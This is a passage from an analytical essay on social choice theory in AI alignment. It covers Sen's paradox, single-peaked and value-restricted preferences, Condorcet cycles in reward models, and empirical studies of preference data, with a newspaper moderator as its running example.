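Mishra illustrates the problem with three possible model outputs about a political party. Output 1 calls the party fascist, output 2 denies that it is, and output 3 describes its agenda as complicated. Rater A ranks them 3-1-2 and rater B ranks them 2-3-1. Mishra argues that respecting the raters' individual preferences means ranking output 3 above output 1 and output 2 above output 3, and that this conflicts with the Pareto condition.

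With these rankings it doesn't. The raters agree only in preferring 3 to 1, so the model can give output 2 without violating anything. To reproduce Sen's example, rater B would have to rank the outputs 1-2-3, wanting the model to take a side and preferring that it attack the party. If A then has the right to decide between 1 and 3, and B between 2 and 3, those rights rule out 1 and 3, and the raters' shared preference for 1 over 2 rules out 2.

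Both versions are single-peaked, but a different output belongs in the middle of the axis in each. In the printed version nobody ranks the neutral output, 3, last, so the axis is 1, 3, 2. In the version with a conflict, output 1 belongs in the middle. The difference matters because if neither rater ever ranks output 3 last, at least one output always survives, even when A still decides between 1 and 3 and B between 2 and 3. For example, if A chooses 3 and B chooses 2, their choices rule out outputs 1 and 3. B must then rank the outputs 2-3-1, so the raters cannot both prefer another output to 2. The other cases work out similarly.

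Single-peakedness can therefore prevent Sen's conflict when the axis is fixed and both people's rights involve the middle option. In the book example, both rights involve c, which Lewd ranks last. To rule out the conflict, one has to know which choices belong to whom and where they lie on the axis, as well as that an axis exists.

Narrowing the task does not avoid Sen's theorem, which needs only two people and three options. Narrowing the group avoids it only if the members agree or have no private choices to protect. Separate models help when each person's model affects only that person. For example, the student can have her classroom chatbot filter out certain language, and her classmates can set theirs differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly propose that each party run its own system when doing so hardly affects outsiders.

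Separate models do not help when people care about each other's models. If the book were an unfiltered chatbot that only one person could use, Prude and Lewd might have exactly the same rankings as they do for the book. The newspaper would then have to decide whether Prude's objection to Lewd's chatbot counts, and the theorem does not settle that. Mishra's recommendation is still good advice for private choices. Mishra also proposes that developers publish the voting rule they use to combine raters' judgements, which would be useful however broad or narrow the model is.

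### A majority that always wins

Majorities can also treat people badly even when there is no cycle and no protected right is involved. Suppose the culture desk closes and the remaining journalists, 51 in news and 50 in sport, vote individually on how to divide the 100 weekly studio hours. Each journalist wants all the hours for their own desk. This profile is single-peaked and value-restricted, like the dispute between two opposed camps over strictness, and majority voting gives news all 100 hours. If the scheduler repeats the vote every week for a year, news gets 5,200 hours and sport gets none.

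Every journalist's vote counts equally and none of them is a dictator, but Mishra notes that non-dictatorship is a weak condition, which even a procedure that gave two people all the power would satisfy. Sport also loses under the Borda count. With three options, giving everything to news scores 102 points, an equal split scores 101, and giving everything to sport scores 100.

When there were three desks, a losing desk could always offer one of the winners a better deal. Sport now has nothing to offer, because news already has every hour. Narrow roles may make this worse. In a parliament, a party that loses on schools may win on transport, or trade its vote on one for support on the other. With a scheduler that decides only studio hours, the same people face the same question every week and have nothing else to trade.

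*Aggregation* describes a system that does not reward the larger group in this way. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, estimates each note's quality separately from its appeal to one political side. In simplified form, with p as the rater's political position and q as the note's slant,

rating = general level + rater's generosity + note's quality + p × q + noise

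A note appears only if its estimated quality is high enough, which generally requires support from people who usually disagree. Suppose the journalists rate each division of the hours from −1 to 1. Let p be 1 for news journalists and −1 for sport journalists, and let the general level and generosity be zero. Each journalist gives 1 to getting all the hours, −1 to getting none and 0.5 to an equal split. The equal split then has a quality of 0.5, while the two extremes have a quality of 0 because p × q accounts for all their support. The extra news journalist does not change these values.

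The method uses ratings instead of rankings, so it assumes that a rating of 0.5 means about the same on both desks. It also gives the journalists a reason to exaggerate. If the news journalists rate the equal split −1, its quality falls to −0.25, below that of either extreme.

### Taking claims out of the vote

A defender of bounded roles can reply that nobody should put such claims to a vote. The newspaper could guarantee each desk a minimum number of hours. If news and sport each get 40 of the 100 hours, the majority can add only the remaining 20 to its own share. If culture reopens and each of the three desks is guaranteed 25 hours, majorities can still cycle over the other 25, but no vote can leave a desk without a programme.

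The newspaper could go further and fix each desk's total studio time, leaving the scheduler to decide only when each desk uses the studio. The desks may still compete for the best times, but they could swap slots, and no desk has to accept a swap that makes it worse off. Whoever fixes the totals now has the difficult decision, with the same three desks and the same possible cycle.

Letting people trade their rights could also resolve Sen's paradox. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd doesn't, which both prefer to Lewd reading it. But once the deal is made, Prude would rather not read it, so Lewd would need some way to check. Enforcing the agreement might intrude on Prude's private life more than the original majority did.

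The most thorough reply is to define the role so that it distributes nothing among the stakeholders. The scheduler might only warn the desks when two of them have booked the studio for the same hour. Everyone benefits from an accurate warning, and the desks settle the clash themselves. Fewer roles qualify than one might expect, because mistakes also affect people unequally. A comment filter that is stricter about slang may remove more abuse overall while silencing more young readers. The newspaper can check by asking who would gain and who would lose from each change of setting. If a change would help some stakeholders at the expense of others, the role does distribute something, even if its description mentions only accuracy.

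## What measured preferences show

Whether a role gives its stakeholders single-peaked or value-restricted rankings is partly a question of fact. Once each stakeholder has ranked the same options, anyone can test the rankings for either property. Researchers have done this with rankings from elections, surveys and tennis. There is less evidence about AI systems, because developers usually ask people to choose between two answers instead of ranking several.

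### Testing five readers' rankings

Suppose five readers rank the moderator's five strictness levels. The last column keeps only levels 2, 3 and 4, in the same order:

| Reader | Ranking | Levels 2, 3 and 4 only |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1-2-3-4-5 | 2-3-4 |
| B | 3-2-1-4-5 | 3-2-4 |
| C | 3-4-2-5-1 | 3-4-2 |
| D | 4-5-3-2-1 | 4-3-2 |
| E | 5-4-2-3-1 | 4-2-3 |

Preferences are value-restricted if every set of three levels includes one that nobody ranks first, nobody ranks second or nobody ranks third within the set. Five levels give ten such sets, and nine of them meet this condition. For example, nobody ranks level 2 last among levels 1, 2 and 3. Levels 2, 3 and 4 fail because readers A, C and E rank them 2-3-4, 3-4-2 and 4-2-3, which form a Condorcet cycle.

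Elkind and colleagues describe a test for single-peakedness that builds the axis from the outside in. Any level that a reader ranks last must go at an end, so levels 1 and 5 are the ends. Among the remaining levels, readers A and B rank level 4 last, C and D rank level 2 last, and E ranks level 3 last. Only two of these three levels can sit next to the ends, so no single axis makes all five readers' preferences single-peaked. If only one or two levels had come last, the test would have placed them and continued inwards, checking which side each belonged on.

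A computer can run both tests quickly, even for long lists. But the axis it finds may have no obvious meaning, as happened in some of the Texas polls. A newspaper that wants to know whether its readers agree about strictness should also test their preferences against the dial's own order.

Majority voting may still rank the options consistently when a profile fails both tests. In this group, level 3 beats every other level, and the full majority ranking is 3-4-2-5-1, the same as reader C's. The newspaper should therefore also compare the options pair by pair.

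### Measuring how far a profile misses

When a profile fails a condition, the newspaper can count how many people it would have to leave out for the rest to meet it. Without reader E, the other four have single-peaked preferences on the strictness dial, so the score S that List and colleagues used for the deliberative polls is 4/5. Value restriction is easier to restore, because leaving out A or C would also remove the only violation.

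The newspaper can also count how many options it would have to remove to make the profile single-peaked. Removing just level 2 or just level 3 is enough. Removing level 4 makes the profile value-restricted but not single-peaked, because A and E then rank the remaining levels 1-2-3-5 and 5-2-3-1, and no single ordering of the levels makes both rankings single-peaked. Level 3 is the majority winner, so removing it would be a poor way to make the profile single-peaked.

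The rankings do not show whether a voter or an option breaks the pattern. In Elkind and colleagues' example of a vote on tax rates, a few voters may be confused, or many may reject a 20% rate on principle because it is the status quo they dislike. Reader E may likewise have made a mistake or may think level 3 is a useless compromise, and the newspaper would have to ask to find out which.

With five options, trying all 60 axes (an axis and its reverse count as one) is an easy way to find the largest group that shares one. For long lists of options, no known method is fast in every case, but one shortcut leaves out at most twice as many people as necessary. It is easy to find the fewest *options* to remove to make preferences single-peaked, but hard to find the fewest people or options to remove to make them value-restricted.

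Two other measures don't exclude anybody. One allows each person a few options that don't fit, so one reader's ranking may be single-peaked apart from level 3 and another's apart from level 5. The other groups options together. Elkind and colleagues imagine a city choosing a site on Main Street for a new library, with several designs for each site. People may have single-peaked preferences about the site but differ in taste about the design. If everyone ranks all the designs for a site next to each other, the city can treat each site as a single option when it looks for an axis.

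None of these measures guarantees a vote without cycles. Suppose reader B swaps his top two levels and now ranks the levels 2-3-1-4-5. His ranking is still single-peaked on the dial, S is still 80%, and levels 2, 3 and 4 are still the only offending set. But level 2 now beats level 3, level 3 beats level 4, and level 4 beats level 2, each by three votes to two, and no level beats all the others. A cycle can occur even when S is nearly 100%, as in the earlier group of 101 people where only one held HLM and S is 99%.

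Near-single-peakedness guarantees a transitive majority relation if the majorities are large enough. Suppose k people don't fit the axis, and the others decide every pair by a margin of more than k votes. Those k people can't reverse any result, so the majority relation is the same as it would be without them. In the example k is 1, but readers A to D tie on levels 2 and 4, so E decides that pair.

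If every pair of options has a majority of more than two-thirds, no cycle is possible, even when people's rankings don't fit a common axis. In a cycle of three options, each person can agree with at most two of the three majority results, because nobody's own ranking is a cycle. The three winning sides therefore average at most two-thirds of the votes.

### Why large groups fail

The exact tests allow no exceptions, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Suppose 98% of a newspaper's readers hold rankings from a safe list, and the other 2% hold rankings that form a cycle with common ones on the list. A random sample of ten readers has an 82% chance of containing none of the 2%. The chance falls to 13% for a sample of 100 and to 0.2% for a sample of 300. The readership is the same in each case, so a failed test on a large sample reveals little about how orderly people's preferences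 are.

Passing by luck is very unlikely even in small groups. Lackner and Lackner (2015), in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences*, calculate how often randomly chosen profiles are single-peaked. If all 120 rankings of five options are equally likely, one person fits a given axis with probability 16/120. For five people,

chance that some axis fits everyone ≤ 60 × (16/120)⁵ ≈ 0.25%

The chance that a group of ten passes the test is at most about one in nine million, so a pass would be strong evidence that something had structured their preferences.

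Real people don't choose rankings at random, and Lackner and Lackner also study models in which people's rankings resemble each other. In the Mallows model, each person's ranking is a noisy copy of a single reference ranking, and single-peaked profiles become likely if there is little enough noise. A bounded role could therefore make preferences single-peaked by bringing people close to one shared ranking. This resembles Arrow's idealist position more than Black's picture of people with different favourites on a common axis.

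### Evidence from real rankings

PrefLib is a public library of preference data that Nicholas Mattei and Toby Walsh started in 2013. Elkind and colleagues, citing a 2017 paper by Mattei and Walsh, report that it contained no single-peaked profile of complete rankings without ties. *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph* (2020) also found no profile with a common axis. PrefLib then had 315 files of such rankings, of which 25 suited that study. One of the 25 held 15 students' rankings of six influences on their performance, which had no common axis.

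The 2020 study looked for a looser structure, in which the options form a network instead of a line. Each person's top two options must be directly linked, and their top three, top four and so on must each form a connected group. Many of the other files had only three or four options and very many voters, so every pair of options was likely to be somebody's top two. Every option then has to be linked to every other, and a network like that excludes no rankings.

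Incomplete rankings pass tests for single-peakedness more easily than complete ones, because the researcher can fill the gaps in whatever way fits the axis. But *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) notes that this kind of single-peakedness is fragile in the PrefLib data.

Allowing two axes gives a partial fit. In 2013, Sui and co-authors found pairs of axes on which between 47% and 65% of the voters in real elections had single-peaked preferences. The other 35% to 53% did not, even though the condition is weak. As in the earlier example, two axes may allow every ranking of four options. The definition that Sui and co-authors used is weaker still, because it restricts only comparisons that involve a voter's favourite. If an option lies between the favourite and another option on both axes, it must rank above that other option. Elkind and colleagues construct a case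 with six options in which everyone who shares a certain favourite satisfies this definition, however they rank the other five.

The evidence on cycles is much more favourable to majority voting. Elkind and colleagues cite five studies, published between 1970 and 1998, which suggest that Condorcet cycles are rare in real elections. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2022) assembled 7,582 more "elections" and found that most had a Condorcet winner. However, most of the "voters" in these elections are not people. In one dataset, each voter is a week's ranking of tennis players. In another, each is one of twelve indicators of the quality of life in cities, which makes that dataset more like a role with twelve standards than one with twelve stakeholders.

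Single-peaked profiles can be absent, partial fits common and cycles rare all at once. Suppose a newspaper's readers rank the three settings as follows:

| Ranking | LMH | MLH | MHL | HML | LHM | HLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of readers | 30% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 8% | 7% |

All six rankings are present, so the profile is neither single-peaked nor value-restricted, but 85% of the readers have rankings that are single-peaked on the axis from light to heavy. Medium beats light by 55% to 45% and heavy by 70% to 30%, and light beats heavy by 58% to 42%, so the majority ranking is medium, light, heavy. The other 15% of readers, who rank medium last, are too few to overturn any of these results, and readers with exactly opposite rankings outnumber them.

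The rarity of cycles is not good evidence that people's preferences have much structure. Lackner and Lackner quote a formula of William Gehrlein's for three candidates and an odd number n of voters. If every way of dividing the voters among the six rankings is equally likely,

chance of a Condorcet winner = 15(n + 3)² / (16(n + 2)(n + 4))

This approaches 15/16, or about 94%, as n grows, so most elections with three candidates would have a winner even if voters' rankings had no structure. The studies of real elections suggest that majority voting would work in a role with a short list of options, but they don't show that the role made it work.

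### Reward models and cycles

A reward model gives each answer a single score, so its scores can never form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if no two answers tie, a reward model can score the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majority relation has no Condorcet cycle.

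If L beats M, M beats H and H beats L, the scores must satisfy r(L) > r(M) > r(H) > r(L), which is impossible. If there is no cycle, the majority relation ranks all the answers from best to worst, and any scores that decrease in that order work.

The theorem is about whether suitable scores exist, and training may not find them even when they do. In the earlier colour example, suitable scores existed because the majority ranking was blue, red, green, but standard training scored red above blue.

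Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. With n answers and at least three raters who rank them at random,

chance of a cycle ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A simple case shows where this comes from. Suppose three raters rank 300 answers, and every ranking is equally likely. Divide the answers into 100 separate sets of three. In each set, the raters form a cycle with probability 12/216, or 1/18, independently of the other sets. The chance that none of the 100 sets contains a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

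Their more general result uses the Luce model, which lets some answers be better liked than others. Each answer has a positive weight. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picks each later choice in the same way from the remaining answers. If light, medium and heavy have weights 2, 1 and 1, a rater ranks them LMH with probability 2/4 × 1/2 = 1/4 and HML with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12.

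This model gives every ranking a positive probability, whatever the weights. Value restriction requires that, among any three options, at least one is never ranked first, never ranked second or never ranked third, so the model excludes value restriction by assumption. The theorem therefore cannot show that a bounded role fails to restrict people's rankings.

The result also applies to a fixed number of raters as the number of answers grows. Adding raters can have the opposite effect. If light has twice the weight of medium, a rater prefers light with probability 2/3, and in a large enough sample a majority will almost certainly prefer light. The same holds for every pair with unequal weights, so the majority relation follows the weights and the cycles disappear. When all the weights are equal, the population is evenly split on every pair, and cycles in a sample arise by chance from which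 raters were sampled.

The theorem is still a serious warning about chatbots, which can answer a question in a vast number of ways when only a few raters may judge the answers. For the moderator's five strictness levels, the argument from separate sets guarantees only a 1-in-18 chance of a cycle among three random raters. A role that actually reduces a decision to a few policies that many stakeholders rank is far from the situation the theorem describes.

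Liu and colleagues recommend learning directly from pairwise preferences when a reward model cannot represent them. In Nash learning from human feedback, two models compete to give the answer that more people would prefer. If there is a Condorcet winner, the trained model always gives that answer. Otherwise, it varies its answers at random, which Liu and colleagues see as a way to preserve minority preferences. This might suit a chatbot asked for opinions, but a newspaper moderator that switched at random between light and heavy moderation would be hard to defend, especially to the stakeholder who dislikes medium moderation for being unpredictable.

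### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues analysed human choices in four areas where an AI system might have to decide (*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, 2026). In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should receive a transplant, given five facts such as years on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. The food data came from 19 participants in the Pittsburgh donation project. The trolley problems came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose between two groups of characters drawn from 20 types. The chatbot data came from Community Alignment, a collection of over 200,000 judgements by people in five countries. The analysis included the 2,387 people who had given enough answers.

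For each person, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit the weighted sum of features that best predicted that person's choices. The chatbot answers had no ready-made features, so the researchers used a language model to turn each answer into numbers, which they reduced to 15 interpretable dimensions.

They then worked out how well various ways of combining people's preferences would serve each person. One method was to let a randomly chosen participant decide. The table compares its loss of total welfare with the best achievable result:

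| Task | Choices per person | Choices predicted correctly | Average majority margin | Welfare lost if a random participant decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Food donations | 45 | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Chatbot answers | 57 | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Trolley problems | 69 | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

In the kidney and food tasks, people mostly agreed on the direction in which each feature should count but disagreed about how much. In the other two, many people gave a feature positive weight and many others gave it negative weight. This is some support for bounded roles, since allocating kidneys or food donations is a much more specific job than answering whatever a chatbot's users ask.

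However, agreement on direction does not rule out majority cycles. The three readers who weighed openness, protection and predictability all wanted more of each, yet their preferences still formed a cycle. The kidney and food tasks have even more features, with five and seven respectively. Agreement on direction did not always produce large majorities either, since the average margin was smaller for food donations than for chatbot answers.

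The margins suggest that cycles are unlikely to be widespread. If the margin is the gap between the two sides' shares of the vote, 0.66 means a majority of 83% and 0.41 means one of about 70%. The majorities in a cycle of three options can average at most two-thirds, and both figures are above that. But an average over many pairs includes easy choices on which nearly everyone agrees. Cycles could still occur among options that divide people more evenly, such as three patients with similar claims to a kidney, and these are also the hardest decisions.

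Conflict within a task can also harm people when there is no cycle. For the chatbot answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues found that maximising total welfare, using standard RLHF and letting a random participant decide each left some annotators worse off than if the system had chosen at random. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare removed this harm but lowered average welfare, and stricter guarantees lowered it further.

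Some of the measured disagreement is probably noise. The fitted weights predicted only 60% of the trolley choices correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their predictions were also overconfident, with a log loss of 1.005 compared with 0.693 for a coin toss (log loss penalises confident mistakes, and lower is better). The trolley data may therefore overstate how divided people are.

The kidney data are more reliable, and they show how often people contradict their own answers. About 23% of the questions repeated one the person had already answered, and people changed their answer on 6.9% of these repeats. If slips are random and equally likely on every answer, about 3.6% of all answers are slips. In a group of 300 people, that is about 11 slips per pair of options, which could easily be enough to fail an exact test even if everyone's real preferences were single-peaked.

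### Why pairwise labels are not enough

Each person in these four datasets made many choices, so the researchers could estimate that person's preferences. Datasets for training chatbots often contain only a few judgements per person, and different people judge different pairs. Researchers can use such labels to find the size of each majority, but not which judgements belong together in one person's ranking.

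Suppose half the readers rank the moderator's settings LMH and half rank them HML. Every pair splits 50–50, and the profile is single-peaked. Now suppose the readers are split equally among all six rankings. Every pair again splits 50–50, but the profile violates value restriction. If each reader labels only one pair, the newspaper can't tell the two profiles apart, no matter how many labels it collects.

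A majority cycle in the labels would show that value restriction fails. If all readers agree on one pair, for example that light is better than medium, value restriction holds for the three options because no one ranks medium first. But whenever people disagree on all three pairs, the pairwise results can't show that value restriction holds, because some possible population violates it and produces exactly the same results.

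A single comparison from each person also can't show that preferences fail to be single-peaked along an axis. On the strictness dial, someone who prefers level 2 to level 4 might have a favourite at level 2, and someone who prefers level 4 might have a favourite there. A researcher could then fill in the rest of both rankings so that they are single-peaked. To test a set of three options, the newspaper needs people who have compared all three pairs or ranked all three options.

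One could get around this by fitting a formula to each person's choices, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did, and using it to rank several options that the person never saw together. Their kidney data and code are public, so anyone could score the same ten patients with each participant's weights and check all 120 sets of three. The result would partly depend on the formula. In the kidney data, adding squared terms to the weighted sum raised the share of correct predictions from 87.8% to 89.1%, which suggests that a weighted sum alone doesn't fully describe some people's preferences. If two patients score almost equally, a small change to the formula could reverse their order and create or remove a cycle.

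### Comparing a narrow role with a broad one

The four tasks do not directly test whether narrowing a role makes rankings more orderly, because they differed in their participants, number of features and amount of data per person. The food participants were involved with one charity, while the chatbot annotators came from five countries. If the two groups had swapped tasks, the pattern of disagreement might have been quite different. The deliberative polls questioned the same people twice, but the amount they had discussed the issue changed between rounds, not the role they were asked to judge.

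A direct test would keep the same people and options and change only the question. The newspaper could ask 200 readers to rank the five strictness levels twice, once by what they want and once by how well each level moderates, with half the readers answering each question first. It could then compare S on the strictness dial, the number of offending sets out of ten, and the size of the majorities. Asking some readers the same question twice would show how much of any difference was due to slips.

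The two sets of rankings should also come from groups of equal size. Small groups get higher scores by chance, since a single person always fits some axis perfectly and two people always have value-restricted preferences. A panel of five experts might therefore score higher than 200 members of the public even if the experts disagreed just as much. A fair comparison would set the experts against many random panels of five drawn from the public.

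The same design would work for expert roles. Suppose ten doctors each rank the same five chatbot answers to a patient's question, first by medical accuracy and then by which answer they would want the patient to receive. If the accuracy rankings were single-peaked or nearly unanimous and the second rankings produced a majority cycle, that would be good evidence that the narrower question removed the conflict. If both sets of rankings produced the same cycle, the doctors would disagree even within the narrow role.
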